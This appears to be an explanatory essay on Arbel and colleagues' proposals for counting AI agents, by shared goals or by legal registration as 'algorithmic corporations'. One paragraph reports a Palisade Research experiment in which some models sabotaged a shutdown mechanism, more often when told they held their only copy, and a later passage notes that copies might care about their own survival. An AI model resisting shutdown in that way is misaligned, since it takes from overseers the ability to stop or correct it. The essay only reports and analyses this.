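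Arbel and colleagues favour counting agents by their goals, because they want the law to deter harmful behaviour by AI systems themselves. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always takes the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, punishing only one achieves little, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

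By this standard, copies of a model with the same weights and instructions can be one agent or many. They can work as one if they share the goal that the user gets help from someone, but they compete if each has the goal of being the one that helps. The latter is called an indexical goal because it refers to whichever copy holds it.

The evidence about how models treat their copies is hard to interpret. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. Those models did so more often when they read in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues suggest that at least some models therefore extend self-interested concern to their copies. But either the lack of other copies or the permanence of the shutdown could have caused the increase.

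Copying and gradual replacement are hard cases under any of the conventions. A developer can copy only the weights, the weights and standing instructions, or everything including the conversation so far. An agent may receive new weights, instructions and memories one at a time until nothing of the original remains. Counting by goals handles such changes better than counting by weights, but it doesn't specify how much a goal can change before the agent becomes a different one.

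### Counting by registration

*How to Count AIs* proposes a legal solution called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court. Identifiable people would own it, but AI systems would run it. The owner would give a managing model a secret digital key, and the manager could issue limited permissions to other models. One copy might be allowed to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100. Each official action would carry a digital signature that others could trace to the A-corp.

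Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of AI identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's actions to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals of its own, which the law could then reward or punish.

Registration would do much to solve the first problem. If one A-corp covered all eighteen Claudes, a court wouldn't need to know which copy approved the change, because the signature would identify the A-corp and the register would identify its owner. The law already treats a company as one legal person, even if all its staff and shareholders change. Registration wouldn't cover some actions, such as those of a copy running outside any A-corp. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could still hold an owner personally liable in some cases, for example if the A-corp had been a cover for fraud.

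The solution to the second problem depends on Arbel and colleagues' prediction that the A-corps that survive will behave like single agents with coherent goals, without anyone having to inspect the models inside. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, and an A-corp would lose both if it had to pay damages. Its manager would therefore have reason to give broad permissions only to models that shared its goals. An A-corp whose manager chose badly would waste its resources and eventually fail.

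Ordinary companies give some reason to doubt this prediction. Many survive for decades despite conflicts between managers, departments and owners, so it seems that an organization can be quite incoherent and still compete. The prediction also assumes that models plan far enough ahead to protect an A-corp's assets, which a copy that exists for twenty minutes may have no reason to do. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an A-corp could contain smaller clusters that one might also call agents, and that individual copies might care about their own survival as well as the A-corp's.

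The law can therefore give a definite count where a system's structure doesn't, but only of legal persons. Two analysts who consult the same register will get the same number, whatever variables or time step they would have chosen, because an owner has already decided what to register together. An owner who split the eighteen Claudes between two A-corps, perhaps to protect some assets from lawsuits, would change the count from one to two without changing any model, prompt or message. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs to discourage people from creating many A-corps, but those costs would have no bearing on how many agents the A-corps contained.
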